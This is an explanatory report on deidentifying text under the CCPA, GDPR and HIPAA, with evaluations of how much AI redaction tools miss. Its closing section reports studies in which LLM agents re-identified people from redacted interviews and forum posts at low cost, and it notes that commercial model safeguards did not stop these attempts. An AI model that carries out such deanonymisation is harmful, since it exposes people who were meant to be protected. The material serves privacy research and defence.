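No court decision or regulatory guidance appears to interpret "reasonably" in this definition. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations*, in force since January 2026, define dozens of terms but not "deidentified". The agency's consumer guide of September 2026 describes deidentified data only as data that "can't be linked back to you", omitting "reasonably".

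The Future of Privacy Forum (2021), a think tank, had asked the agency to consult experts on what role technical, legal and administrative controls should play in deidentification. One practical question is whether a contract against re-identification helps show that data cannot reasonably be linked to a person, or only satisfies the separate requirement to have a contract. If it helps, a company could share fairly detailed tickets with a trustworthy recipient. Otherwise, the company would have to redact the tickets to the same degree for every recipient.

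The FTC's report is probably the best guide, since much of the definition's wording comes from it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Adopts Final Privacy Report* (2012), a law firm's summary, explains that the measures a company should take depend on how it collects and uses the data. A company would presumably have to do more before publishing complaints about medicines than before sharing delivery times with one contractor. But the FTC offered its framework as best practice, and California's courts don't have to follow it. The report also dates from 2012, when searching local newspapers for a cello teacher would have taken a stranger more effort than it does now.

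### Aggregate and pseudonymised information

Aggregate consumer information concerns a group or category of people, contains no individual identities, and is not reasonably linkable to any consumer or household. "In March, 214 customers in the county reported a lost parcel" would qualify. The definition excludes individual deidentified records, so a collection of individual tickets would not qualify, however heavily the company had redacted them.

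Aggregate information, like deidentified information, is not personal information, but it requires no public commitment or contracts. The law firm BCLP's *What Qualifies as Aggregate or De-Identified Information Under the CCPA* explains that the definition of aggregate information depends only on the data, while the definition of deidentified information also depends on how a company holds the data. Presenting information as a count does not guarantee that it qualifies as aggregate. For example, "One music teacher in Brisk Harbour lost an inhaler" would still point to Marta.

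The CCPA defines pseudonymised information much as the GDPR does. It excludes deidentified and aggregate information from personal information but has no exclusion for pseudonymised information, so pseudonymising information does not by itself stop it from being personal information. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave pseudonymised data as an example of information that looks unidentifiable but that a company can still readily connect to a person.

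This affects surrogate substitution. As long as the parcel company keeps the table linking "Elena Novak" to Marta, its tickets are pseudonymised at best. Deleting the table may not be enough if the same invented name appears on all her tickets, because a reader can combine their details. The CCPA's list of unique identifiers, as reproduced in the 2019 bill, includes a "unique pseudonym". Auerbach similarly warned in the draft that scrambling a pseudonym with a mathematical function does not deidentify an otherwise rich dataset.

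### When a consumer asks for her data

Under the CCPA, Marta can ask the parcel company for the personal information it has collected about her, but it does not have to re-identify or link information that it does not maintain as personal information. Without this rule, the company might have to compare thousands of deidentified tickets with its customer records to find hers, which would undo the protection that redaction gave everyone else.

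The rule does not cover a redacted copy that is still personal information. The company can still find Marta's masked ticket, so it could not refuse to produce the ticket just because her name is missing.

Deidentification can also satisfy a request for deletion. An earlier version of the regulations, quoted by the data security company Spirion, allowed a business to comply by deidentifying or aggregating the personal information. The parcel company could therefore erase Marta's original message and keep a deidentified version for its analysis of lost parcels, but masking her name and account number would not be enough to deidentify it.

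### The masked ticket in California

Suppose that Brisk Harbour is in California and that the parcel company meets one of the CCPA's thresholds. The masked ticket fails the factual standard because a reader can use the newspaper to link it to Marta and infer that she has asthma. A public commitment and a contract would not help. California's exclusion of publicly available information also makes no difference, because the newspaper did not report the lost parcel or the inhaler.

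The company would probably also fail the requirement to take reasonable measures. Its tool masks names and account numbers but leaves jobs, schools and news events in place, which anyone who read a few tickets would notice.

The rewritten version, "A customer complains that the company lost a parcel containing medicine", comes much closer to meeting the definition. An outsider could not reasonably connect it with Marta, but the company might still match it to her original message. The definition does not specify whether the company's own records count, but the separate treatment of pseudonymised information suggests that they do. The company should at least remove the times of receipt, change the order of the tickets and keep the originals where its analysts cannot access them. It would still need to make the public commitment and have a contract with anyone who receives the tickets.

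### Patient data and HIPAA's two methods

Deidentified patient data has its own rules, which build on the two methods of deidentification in HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

Under the safe harbor method, a hospital removes 18 listed types of identifier. These include names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, most geographic details smaller than a state, dates more precise than a year, and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Under the expert determination method, a qualified expert concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis.

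A redaction tool suits the safe harbor method because most of the 18 items to be removed are types of detail that a tool can label. Suppose a doctor's note reads "Marta Keller, seen on 3 March, teaches cello at the only music school in Brisk Harbour." The tool would remove the name, the day and month, and the town. It might well leave "teaches cello at the only music school", although a careful reviewer could treat this as a unique characteristic. The doctor might also know that the rest of the note would identify Keller.

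According to Goodwin's *Deidentified Under HIPAA, But Regulated Under the CCPA* (2022), the federal office that enforces HIPAA interprets "actual knowledge" narrowly. A hospital does not have it merely because it knows of studies in which researchers re-identified similar data. The CCPA's definition of "deidentified" contains no such allowance, so a hospital note could be deidentified under HIPAA and remain personal information in California.

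California's legislature largely removed this conflict in 2020. The provision, as reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, exempts information from the CCPA if a company has deidentified it by a HIPAA method and it comes from patient information originally handled by an organisation subject to HIPAA, California's medical confidentiality law or the federal rules on human research. The exemption ends if someone re-identifies the information.

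The exemption depends on where the information came from, so a parcel company cannot use it for help-desk messages. Even if the company removed all 18 types of identifier from Marta's complaint, it would still have to meet the CCPA's ordinary definition of deidentified. Retailers and banks therefore cannot rely on a redaction tool's HIPAA setting alone.

Under the statute in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), no business or other person may re-identify exempt patient data except for listed purposes such as treatment, public health, certain research and testing. The holder may hire an outsider to test the deidentification if the contract bans any other use of the results and requires the tester to return or destroy them. The CCPA's ordinary definition of deidentified data mentions only tests by the business itself, so a retailer that hires an outside tester would be wise to copy these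 terms.

A contract to sell or license deidentified patient information must state that the data includes such information, prohibit re-identification, and allow further disclosure only to recipients who accept the same or stricter terms. This rule applies if either party lives or does business in California. Goodwin notes that it may surprise companies below the CCPA's thresholds and could conceivably cover nonprofits.

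### The two legal tests compared

The contrast between the GDPR and the CCPA on identifiability is weaker now that the EDPB's draft accepts an insignificant likelihood of identification. Older comparisons tended to present the GDPR as far stricter. National Law Review's *Tomato, To-Ma-Toe*, for example, contrasted California's word "reasonably" with the European regulators' view that anonymisation must irreversibly prevent identification. The clearest remaining difference is that California also regulates the holder's promises and contracts.

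| | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | Nobody can identify the person using means reasonably likely to be used | Nobody can reasonably infer information about a particular consumer or link the text to one |
| **Contracts** | Can strengthen technical measures but not replace them | Compulsory with every recipient |
| **Public promises** | Not required | Compulsory |
| **Whose perspective counts** | The holder's and that of others who might realistically obtain the data; for a processor, the controller's | Not specified, but the business that possesses the information must meet the conditions |
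| **One identifiable record** | Under the EDPB's draft, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data unless the controller separates it | No rule for whole datasets; the other records can probably still be deidentified |

The question of perspective matters most when one organisation sends coded data to another. In Bloomberg Government's *Anonymization at Crossroads as AI and Global Laws Pose Hurdles* (2025), Freshfields lawyers say recent European case law focuses on the means of identification reasonably available to the holder. A consultancy that cannot decode the comments it receives may therefore hold anonymous data, as in the *SRB* case. For the comments to count as deidentified in California, the consultancy would also need to protect them, make a public commitment and bind any further recipients.

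### A file that passes one test and fails the other

Suppose the parcel company delivers in both Portugal and California. It uses a language model to rewrite each of 10,000 tickets as a single sentence, like the one about the lost medicine. It removes the times, shuffles the sentences, has reviewers check each one for unusual details, and deletes the original messages. It then posts the file on its website for anyone to download.

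Under the GDPR, the file is probably anonymous. The company no longer has the originals to match the sentences against, and if the reviewers did their work well, no reader can connect a sentence with a customer. The company can publish the file without promising anything or signing a contract.

The file would probably meet California's factual standard as well, but it is not deidentified, because the company's privacy policy contains no commitment and people can download the file without accepting any terms. The company could easily add the commitment, but the contracts would be harder because each downloader would have to agree to the full set of conditions. These include making a public commitment, which is an odd requirement for a student who wants the file for a class project. If the company only wants to show how often parcels go missing, it could publish aggregate counts instead and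 avoid both requirements.

No decision has settled whether these sentences are personal information at all, so meeting the conditions for deidentified information is safer than arguing that they are not. The company could argue that personal information has to concern a particular consumer, and nobody can tell which consumer each sentence is about. But the definition covers information that "relates to" or "describes" a particular consumer, without the word "reasonably" in either phrase, and each sentence describes one real customer's complaint.

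The opposite result could occur if the company shares the file with one contractor, makes the public commitment and signs the right contract, but its reviewers miss ten identifiable tickets. Under the EDPB's draft, the whole file would count as containing personal data until the company separated those ten. In California, the ten would be personal information, but the other 9,990 could probably still count as deidentified. If the ten leaked, the customers' right to sue would depend partly on whether the information was "nonredacted", a separate term in the CCPA's provision on data breaches.

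## How much do redaction models miss?

OpenAI reports that its Privacy Filter misses about 2% of the personal text in a standard benchmark and about 20% in a set of legal and medical questions. Independent evaluations of this and other tools report miss rates from about 1% to more than 90%, depending on the tool, the text and what the evaluators count as personal.

### How a model marks a name

OpenAI first trained Privacy Filter as an ordinary generative language model, which predicts each word from the words before it. It then replaced the part of the model that outputs words with one that outputs labels, and trained the result on text with the personal details marked. Each layer of the converted model uses up to 128 tokens in both directions, so the model can identify "Keller" in "Keller, who teaches cello" as a person from the words that follow the name.

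The model assigns each token a probability for each of 33 labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Marta" has a 60% probability of beginning a name, 30% of being a whole name and 10% of not being personal. "Keller" has a 50% probability of not being personal and 45% of ending a name. Choosing the most likely label for each token separately would mark the beginning of a name but not its end.

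A second component, the decoder, prevents this by comparing only valid sequences. Marking both words as one name scores 0.60 × 0.45, or 0.27. Marking "Marta" alone scores 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.15, and marking neither scores 0.05, so the decoder marks the full name. In practice, the decoder compares sequences for the whole text, and six adjustable terms raise or lower the score for starting a span, continuing it, ending it or leaving text unmarked.

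Adjusting the model's bonus for starting a span of masked text trades precision against recall. If the model assigns a 40% probability to "Rose" being a name, a modest bonus will cause it to mask the word. The company will then catch more customers called Rose, but it will also mask the word in more complaints about flowers.

### Recall, precision and F1

Suppose a batch of tickets contains ten personal details and a tool flags twelve passages. Eight of those passages are personal details and four are not, so the tool has missed two of the ten.

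- Recall is the share of personal details found: 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80.
- Precision is the share of flagged passages that are personal: 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.73.

F1 is convenient for ranking tools, but it treats missed personal details and unnecessary redactions as equally serious. A tool with a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.80 has the same F1 as one with those figures reversed, but it leaves a third of the personal details in place instead of a fifth. Recall is the better guide to privacy, although a tool could get perfect recall by masking every word.

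Scores also depend on whether a test counts tokens or exact spans. If a tool masks "Marta" and leaves "Keller", it has found half of the name's tokens but not the exact span. In a test on passwords and keys left in software code, Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.842 by token and 0.617 by exact span.

### What the model card reports

OpenAI's main benchmark is PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic collection in six European languages. Privacy Filter's token recall there was 0.980 and its precision 0.940. Some of the apparent false alarms were personal details that the benchmark did not label. A reasoning model reviewed the disputed passages and identified about 10,000 such details, and human reviewers agreed on all 100 that they checked. With those excluded, precision rose to 0.968 and recall was almost unchanged. OpenAI also left out the benchmark's categories that have no counterpart among the model's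 eight labels, so 0.980 is the recall only for the kinds of detail the model is meant to find.

The results were much weaker on SPY, a synthetic collection of legal questions and medical consultations, where recall was 0.795 and precision 0.414. Part of the difference comes from SPY's labelling rules, which count only details about the person asking the question, so masking a relative's name is a false alarm. SPY also contains unusual types of account number. When OpenAI trained the model further on a tenth of SPY's training data, recall rose to 0.960 and precision to 0.963. With a hundredth of the data, recall rose to 0.871.

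OpenAI also tested how much the model relies on context. It generated about 1,200 short English examples for each of three conditions: a clue before the detail ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"), a clue after it, and no clue.

| Recall | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds of detail | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |
| Names | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Email addresses | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
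| Phone numbers | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Postal addresses | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |

An email address is recognisable from its form, but a bare string of digits could be a phone number or a part number. The figures for postal addresses should concern help desks, because customers often reply with only the address when an agent asks where to deliver a parcel. If a company redacts each message separately, the model sees the address without the question that would help identify it. Submitting the whole conversation, which the model can process, would probably work better.

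In synthetic tests in 13 other languages, recall ranged from 0.801 in Hausa to 0.931 in Portuguese. Unusual formats also caused misses. Recall was 0.674 when writers spelled out digits as words and 0.631 when extra spaces broke up a personal detail, but 0.976 for email and web addresses written with "[dot]". Line breaks inside a detail mainly lowered precision, to 0.453. Some of these test sets had fewer than 100 examples.

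The model's recall also fell as the distance grew between an earlier clue and the personal data it helped identify. In one example, a customer says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number only after a long stretch of unrelated chat.

OpenAI says its redaction model may miss details such as uncommon personal names, regional naming conventions, initials and references with many honorifics. The model may also mask public organisations, places and common nouns when the context is ambiguous. In the model card, OpenAI warns that the model does not guarantee anonymisation or compliance. It recommends that users test the model on their own kind of text and keep human reviewers for sensitive material such as medical, legal and financial records.

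### Comparisons with Presidio and Google's tool

In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the model on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages and compared it with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool, which combines pattern rules with named entity recognition. On 2,000 examples from PII-Masking-300k, Privacy Filter had an F1 of 0.855 and Presidio 0.431. But Privacy Filter's recall was 0.849, far below the 0.980 that OpenAI reported for the same dataset. Uppala counted exact spans, while OpenAI counted tokens after some cleaning of the labels, so a buyer needs to know what a vendor counted to interpret a claim of 98%.

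The customer-support messages in Uppala's tests most resemble the parcel company's tickets. On the English messages, Privacy Filter had a recall of 0.841 and a precision of 0.462, so more than half of what it flagged did not match a labelled detail. On English financial documents, its recall was 0.490, largely because it missed details in running prose, such as employers' names.

GPT-4o, a bigger, general language model from 2024, scored higher than Privacy Filter on medical questions, with an F1 of 0.702 against 0.464, but lower on customer support, with 0.420 against 0.596.

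Uppala found that Privacy Filter did much worse on people's names in other scripts. On a general benchmark with encyclopedic text, its F1 for names was 0.397 in English, 0.038 in Farsi and 0.027 in Ukrainian. OpenAI's own test had found an F1 of 0.895 in Russian, which also uses the Cyrillic alphabet. Encyclopedic text tends to name public figures, whom a filter for private individuals may rightly leave alone. That could explain the low score in English, but it is unlikely to explain why the Ukrainian score was so much lower.

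*Anonymous-by-Construction* (Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito, 2026) compared tools on more than 10,000 customer-service conversations containing invented customer details. Presidio found 56% of the details and Google's Data Loss Prevention service found 65%. The researchers' own method, which used language models running on local computers to replace details with invented ones, found 99% with each of two models. The researchers instructed the models to replace every number, personal or not. These percentages measure recall, the share of personal details found, so they do not reflect unnecessary replacements.

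Presidio did worse still on details that do not follow a standard pattern. *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that grades details by sensitivity, found that Presidio caught 7% of the most sensitive ones, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio caught 2% of partial mentions and 7% of disguised ones. *RAT-Bench* (2026) similarly found that recall fell sharply for tools based on named entity recognition when people spelled out names or addresses, while the recall of language models often changed little. Uppala used Presidio without any of the custom rules that users can add, so a carefully configured installation should do better than these figures.

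### Hospital records

Synthetic text is easy to publish but may be tidier than real text. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025) tested models on 3,650 real records from a group of hospitals in Oxford, each marked up by two clinicians. Microsoft's Azure de-identification service performed best, with a recall of 0.950 and a precision of 0.928. GPT-4, given ten examples, had a recall of 0.924. When the clinicians were measured against each other, their recall was 0.986, and they disagreed only where one of them had overlooked something.

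Accuracy varies widely between kinds of record, which the averages don't show. GPT-4's F1 was 0.949 on general tissue reports, which follow a template, and 0.672 on reports of bone and joint X-rays, which are free text and mention many fractures named after people. Another tool, AnonCAT, initially found only 24% of phone numbers because it did not recognise the hospitals' internal extensions and pager numbers. After training on 365 local examples, it found 99%, but its recall for names fell from 0.981 to 0.785.

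Specialised models tend to have an advantage on clinical text. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports that its model found 99.7% of the personal characters in a synthetic English benchmark, against 96.3% for Privacy Filter. Privacy Filter masked less of the non-personal text, 0.9% against 1.6%. In another test, supplying the names of patients and caregivers from the record system raised Privacy Filter's recall by about four percentage points. The parcel company could do the same, since it already knows the name and account number of most people who write to it.

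### Benchmarks annotated by hand

Many product benchmarks count only the details on a fixed list. The Text Anonymization Benchmark, a set of court cases, is broader. Its annotators marked by hand anything that carried a risk of re-identification, in eight categories that include organisations, quantities and demographic attributes such as occupation. By that standard, leaving "I teach cello" in Marta's ticket would be a miss.

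The benchmark's method measures recall by entity as well as by token. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) applies this to several tools by searching the redacted text for each marked entity. If a complaint names Marta five times and a tool masks four of those mentions, it has masked 80% of them, but a reader can still see her name.

*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 annotated documents, about half of them based on real ones. Its score divides the coverage of details that must be masked by the number of those details plus penalties for unnecessary or ragged masking. Privacy Filter scored 0.58, level with the best of the small models. The strongest general language models, equipped with software tools, averaged 0.71. These scores do not measure recall, so 0.58 does not mean that Privacy Filter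 missed 42% of the details.

The same researchers asked 85 people to redact some of the documents. The participants agreed with the benchmark on 89.4% of the details labeled for removal and 94.1% of the text labeled safe, but on only 47.7% of the details whose sensitivity depends on context. Marta's "only music school" would probably be one of these. For such details, a tool's miss rate partly reflects the opinions of whoever labeled the benchmark.

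### Whose names the tools miss

Average recall can hide large differences between customers. *Behind the Mask* (2022) tested how well tools from Amazon, Google and Microsoft detected names. In one set of names, Google's tool missed 51.2% of Asian and Pacific Islander names and 18.6% of white people's names. For the same two groups, Amazon's missed 38.2% and 25.3%, and Microsoft's missed 29.2% and 25.8%. In another set, Google's tool missed 56.3% of Black people's names and 29.2% of white people's, while Amazon's rates for the two groups were only two percentage points apart. The companies have probably changed these products since, so the exact figures are out of date.

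Language models have a related weakness. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real but uncommon names that differ by one letter from the name of something other than a person, such as the Brazilian name Albanir, which resembles Albania. They put each name into short passages that could describe either a person or a thing, and compared the results with those for 200 names popular in the United States.

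GPT-5 recognised 97% of popular names, 72% of uncommon names and 12% of names that resemble minerals. Overall, GPT-5-mini did better, recognising 86% of names, and Flair, an older named-entity tool, recognised 83%. Volunteers also found the task hard, recognising about two-thirds of the names in a survey made up mostly of names the models often got wrong.

The researchers chose names and passages that would confuse a model, so their results do not give a miss rate for Brazilians or any other group. Newer models in the same families generally had better recall. Still, models rarely missed popular American names, and a customer with an unfamiliar name is at greater risk of being missed. In its draft, the EDPB considers every person in a dataset, so good average recall would not make up for that greater risk.

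Customers can also accidentally interfere with a language model. Pham and colleagues tested the prompts behind Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising conversations without private details. Uncommon names appeared in 3.9% of the summaries, and in 18.2% when the user's message also asked for the name to stay intact "even if it looks like a typo". A customer who writes "please spell my name exactly as above" might likewise make a redaction model more likely to leave the name in.

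### From missed details to exposed documents

An organisation usually cares more about how many documents still contain personal details than about how many details a tool misses. If a tool finds each detail independently with probability *r*, the probability that it finds all *n* details in a document is *r*ⁿ, so the probability that it misses at least one is 1 − *r*ⁿ.

If a model has a recall of 98% and misses each detail independently, the chance that it leaves at least one personal detail in a document containing ten is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. In a million such documents, about 183,000 would still contain personal data.

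| Recall per detail | 3 details | 10 details | 50 details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 49% | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| 98% | 6% | 18% | 64% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

To leave a detail in only one document in a thousand, with ten details in each, a tool would need a recall of 99.99%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so that missing one detail makes the tool no more likely to miss the next, but real errors cluster. A tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it again two lines later, and it can miss details throughout a message in an unfamiliar language or a badly scanned form.

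The number of documents affected depends on how the misses cluster. A million documents with ten personal details each contain ten million details, and a tool with 98% recall misses 200,000 of them. If every miss falls in a different document, 200,000 documents are affected. If the misses cluster completely, only 20,000 are affected, but all ten details in each one remain visible. The estimate of 183,000, which assumes that misses are independent, is therefore close to the maximum number of affected documents, but it doesn't show how much clustering could expose about the people in them.

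In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on 3,000 notes by emergency nurses in Bordeaux. Of these, 935 contained identifiers, 1,919 in total, or about two per note. The best model, Mistral 7B, found 96.25% of the identifiers. If its errors were independent and each of the 935 notes had exactly the average number of identifiers, about 7.5% of those notes would have kept at least one. The actual figure was 6.7%. For Llama 2, which found 80.4% of the identifiers, the same calculation gives 36%, and the actual figure was 31%. The actual figures are lower partly because the number of identifiers varies between notes, and probably also because missed identifiers cluster in the same notes.

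Mistral's errors show how misses cluster. In 29 of the 63 notes that it failed to redact fully, it had declared the whole note free of identifiers. It missed locations in 44 notes, often the names of health or social services, and 15 of those involved an abbreviation or acronym. Only four notes still contained a person's name, and one of those names was a patient's.

A missed detail does not always identify someone. An email address can be enough by itself, but a stray date may reveal little. Even if a model misses nothing, the document is not necessarily anonymous, because indirect identifiers may remain.

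### Why scores do not carry over to other text

In the studies above, the same tool's recall can vary by tens of percentage points between collections, partly because the collections differ in form. According to Brynjólfsson and colleagues, the median sample in the dataset family behind PII-Masking-300k contains three annotated details, while the median document in their own benchmark contains 108. Their documents include long forms and tables, where a value may be far from the heading that explains it.

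A method can also work in one field and fail in another. In the customer-service comparison by Albanese and colleagues, a method that masks words that a language model predicts poorly caught 98% of the personal details. Myntti (2025), in *Zero-Shot Approach to Redacting Personally Identifiable Information in Medical Reports*, tested the same method on synthetic medical records in English, Finnish and Spanish, and concluded that it could not reliably detect personal information. In a routine chat about a refund, the poorly predicted words are mostly names and numbers, but in a medical record many of them are presumably diagnoses and drugs.

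With the same error rates, a tool has lower precision on text that contains fewer personal details. Suppose a tool flags 98% of personal words and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one word in ten is personal, its precision is 92%. In the Oxford records, where 3.65% of the words were personal, it would be 79%. If only one word in a hundred is personal, about half of the words it masks would be harmless.

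Several of these evaluations also used models that their makers have since replaced, and current models may well do better. To find out what a tool misses in its own text, an organisation has to check a sample of that text.

### What over-redaction costs

Setting a tool to mask more words raises recall, but too much masking makes the text useless. Llama 3 8B, a small language model in the Oxford study, found 99% of the personal words with a precision of 0.077, which means it removed about twelve other words, including diagnoses and symptoms, for every personal one. Another small model, Gemma 7B, invented medical history and treatment advice. Kuo and colleagues noted that such inventions may not identify anyone but can mislead researchers who use the records.

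Redaction can make text less useful even when it deletes the right details. Albanese and colleagues asked a language model questions about 50 customer conversations before and after redaction. When the method that reached 98% recall deleted words, the model correctly answered only 26% of the questions that depended on a name or similar detail. It answered 75% correctly when the same method substituted other words, and 96% when the better of the two local language models wrote the replacements. The researchers converted the replacements back to the originals before scoring, so the 75% and 96% figures apply to an organisation that keeps a table linking the two, and its text is therefore pseudonymised at best.

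Surrogate substitution may be enough without a table if the task does not depend on who is who. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found sensitive personal data in nearly 16,000 scanned documents from a public research collection and replaced it with plausible made-up data. None of an image classifier's predictions for 445 résumés changed as a result. That classifier only sorts pages by type, which is easier than working out why parcels go missing.

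Substitution also makes the tool's remaining errors harder to see. A reviewer who finds "Keller" in a ticket full of [NAME] labels knows that the tool missed it. If the tool replaces names with invented ones instead, "Keller" looks invented too, both to the reviewer and to an outsider trying to identify the customer.

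## Can people be identified after every name has been removed?

People can still be identified if the text describes them in enough detail and some of the same details appear online. In several experiments from 2026, AI agents with ordinary web search identified people from interviews that contained no names. They succeeded on about 3% of a set of real interviews and nearly half of a set of synthetic interviews about people with a public profile. A redaction tool that removed every direct identifier would not have stopped the agents, because they worked from the jobs, projects and turns of phrase that such a tool leaves in the text.

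### How ordinary details add up

Details that many people share can together point to one person, because each detail left in a redacted text rules out some of the people who could have written it. Suppose that the parcel company had masked Brisk Harbour as well as Marta's name, and that she lives in a country of 10 million adults. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that one adult in 5,000 teaches the cello, which leaves 2,000 people. If one cello teacher in 20 works at the only music school in a town, 100 remain. If one person in 1,000 appeared in a newspaper that Saturday after a fire, the expected number of people who fit all three descriptions by chance is 0.1, so a reader who finds one such person has very probably found Marta. This calculation assumes that the details are unrelated.

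Researchers have long known that people can be identified in structured data after their names are removed. In 2000 Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, date of birth and sex together single out about 87% of Americans, and in 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Such attacks required specialist knowledge, purpose-built algorithms and a lot of checking by hand.

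In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can re-identify people without a specialist's help. They repeated a version of the Netflix attack with agents that had only general instructions in plain language. Each agent received a few of one person's ratings, with the stars and dates slightly altered, and had to find that person among 1,000 anonymous rating histories. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right person 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 53.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the specialists' hand-built algorithm. With eight ratings, every method exceeded 97%.

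### What a model can infer about a writer

A table of ratings can be matched against other records directly, but someone has to read a text to find out what it reveals. Language models can now do that reading cheaply. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well nine models could infer eight attributes, including location, age, income and occupation, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best result was about 85% correct on the first guess, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where that manoeuvre is common.

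Even after the researchers ran the comments through commercial anonymisation tools, the models could still infer many attributes, partly from regional slang such as "hook turn", which no list of personal details would include. However, human readers had supplied the correct answers by studying the same profiles, so the 85% figure measures agreement with careful readers rather than with verified facts.

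Identifying clues tend to be concentrated in a small part of a person's writing. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that traces each inference to the posts behind it. The system correctly inferred age or sex in 84.6% of cases for 208 real Reddit users, and the typical inference rested on about 3% of the person's posts. When a model saw only those posts, it was still right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of posts chosen at random. An organisation could therefore protect people by changing a small part of what they wrote, if it could find that part, which would differ from one writer to the next.

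Knowing that someone is a woman of about forty in Melbourne narrows the search for her identity, though it isn't enough to identify her. An agent that can use the web can then continue the search.

### From a profile to a name

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. A thousand were with members of the general workforce, 125 with scientists and 125 with people in creative jobs. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Because anyone could download the interviews, they soon became the main real-world test of redaction against AI agents.

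*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) focused on the scientists. A model picked out the 24 transcripts that mentioned published work, and an agent searched the web for that work. Li checked the agent's seven most confident matches by hand and accepted six. A match with a paper narrows the speaker down to its authors, and a match with a dissertation identifies the speaker because a dissertation has only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50, and the safeguards built into commercial models did not prevent these attempts.

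In several of these cases, the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out the details that made a project recognisable. Help desk employees also draw out such details. When one asks Marta what was in the parcel and why it was urgent, her answers add to what a redaction tool will later have to remove.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the same scientists, all of whom had talked about past research. Their agent named 11 and gave no name for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the 11 names correct, a precision of 82%, but could not verify them with certainty. They found that the other two names conflicted with the transcripts.

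To have answers they could check, the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and account handles, then asked the agent to identify each user. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. The agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile. These users were not trying to hide their identities, so recall would probably be lower for users who are.

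### Matching one account to another

An attacker may also want to know whether two accounts belong to the same person. In a larger experiment, Lermen's team tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their system could decline to answer, so a stricter threshold for answering produced fewer but more reliable matches. It found 54% of the people at 90% precision and 45% at 99% precision. A version of the old Netflix method found 0.1% at either level.

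In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's posts into two accounts, one for a general film forum and one for more specialised film forums, and tried to match them by the films discussed. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. If a redacted archive shows which tickets came from the same customer, a frequent complainer is therefore easier to identify than someone who wrote once.

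Agents seem to get less identifying information from everyday conversation. Ko and colleagues picked 30 revealing conversations from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, masked the names, email addresses and file paths, and gave the conversations to an agent all at once. It identified one person, which the researchers could confirm because at most 12 people could have written the conversations. For the rest, it could usually only describe a broad group. The same agent did better on old AOL search histories, identifying ten people from 40 histories. The researchers had chosen those 40 from about 1.6 million because the same places, jobs or interests kept coming up in them.

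### AgentDoxx: interviews with an answer key

Nobody can measure how many people an agent fails to identify without knowing who the real interviewees are. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, therefore created 822 synthetic interviews about real people whose identities they knew. All 822 had introduced themselves in public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. A language model used those pages to write an interview with each person about AI at work. The researchers then reviewed the text for direct identifiers and removed every personal name. Paid evaluators distinguished these interviews from real ones with 49.3% accuracy, no better than chance.

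Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of model and settings. The five best each named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the subjects correctly. Two of those five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which people can run on their own computers without a provider monitoring for misuse.

The models' confidence ratings were perhaps their most useful output for an attacker, who could use them to discard most of the wrong names without knowing anything about the subjects. A model could suggest several people for one interview. For six configurations, only 18% to 45% of all suggested names were right, but 89% to 97% of those marked high-confidence were. However, fewer than half of the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled "high" were correct, compared with 97% of those it labelled "very high".

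Finding the right web page was the hard part. Once the subject's name appeared in the search results, the agents answered correctly 91.2% of the time, but even the best configuration found the name for only 53.3% of the interviews. Three open-weight models named 15% to 28% of the subjects without web access, using what they had learned in training. Removing a revealing page from the web would therefore not reliably protect someone whom a model can already identify without searching.

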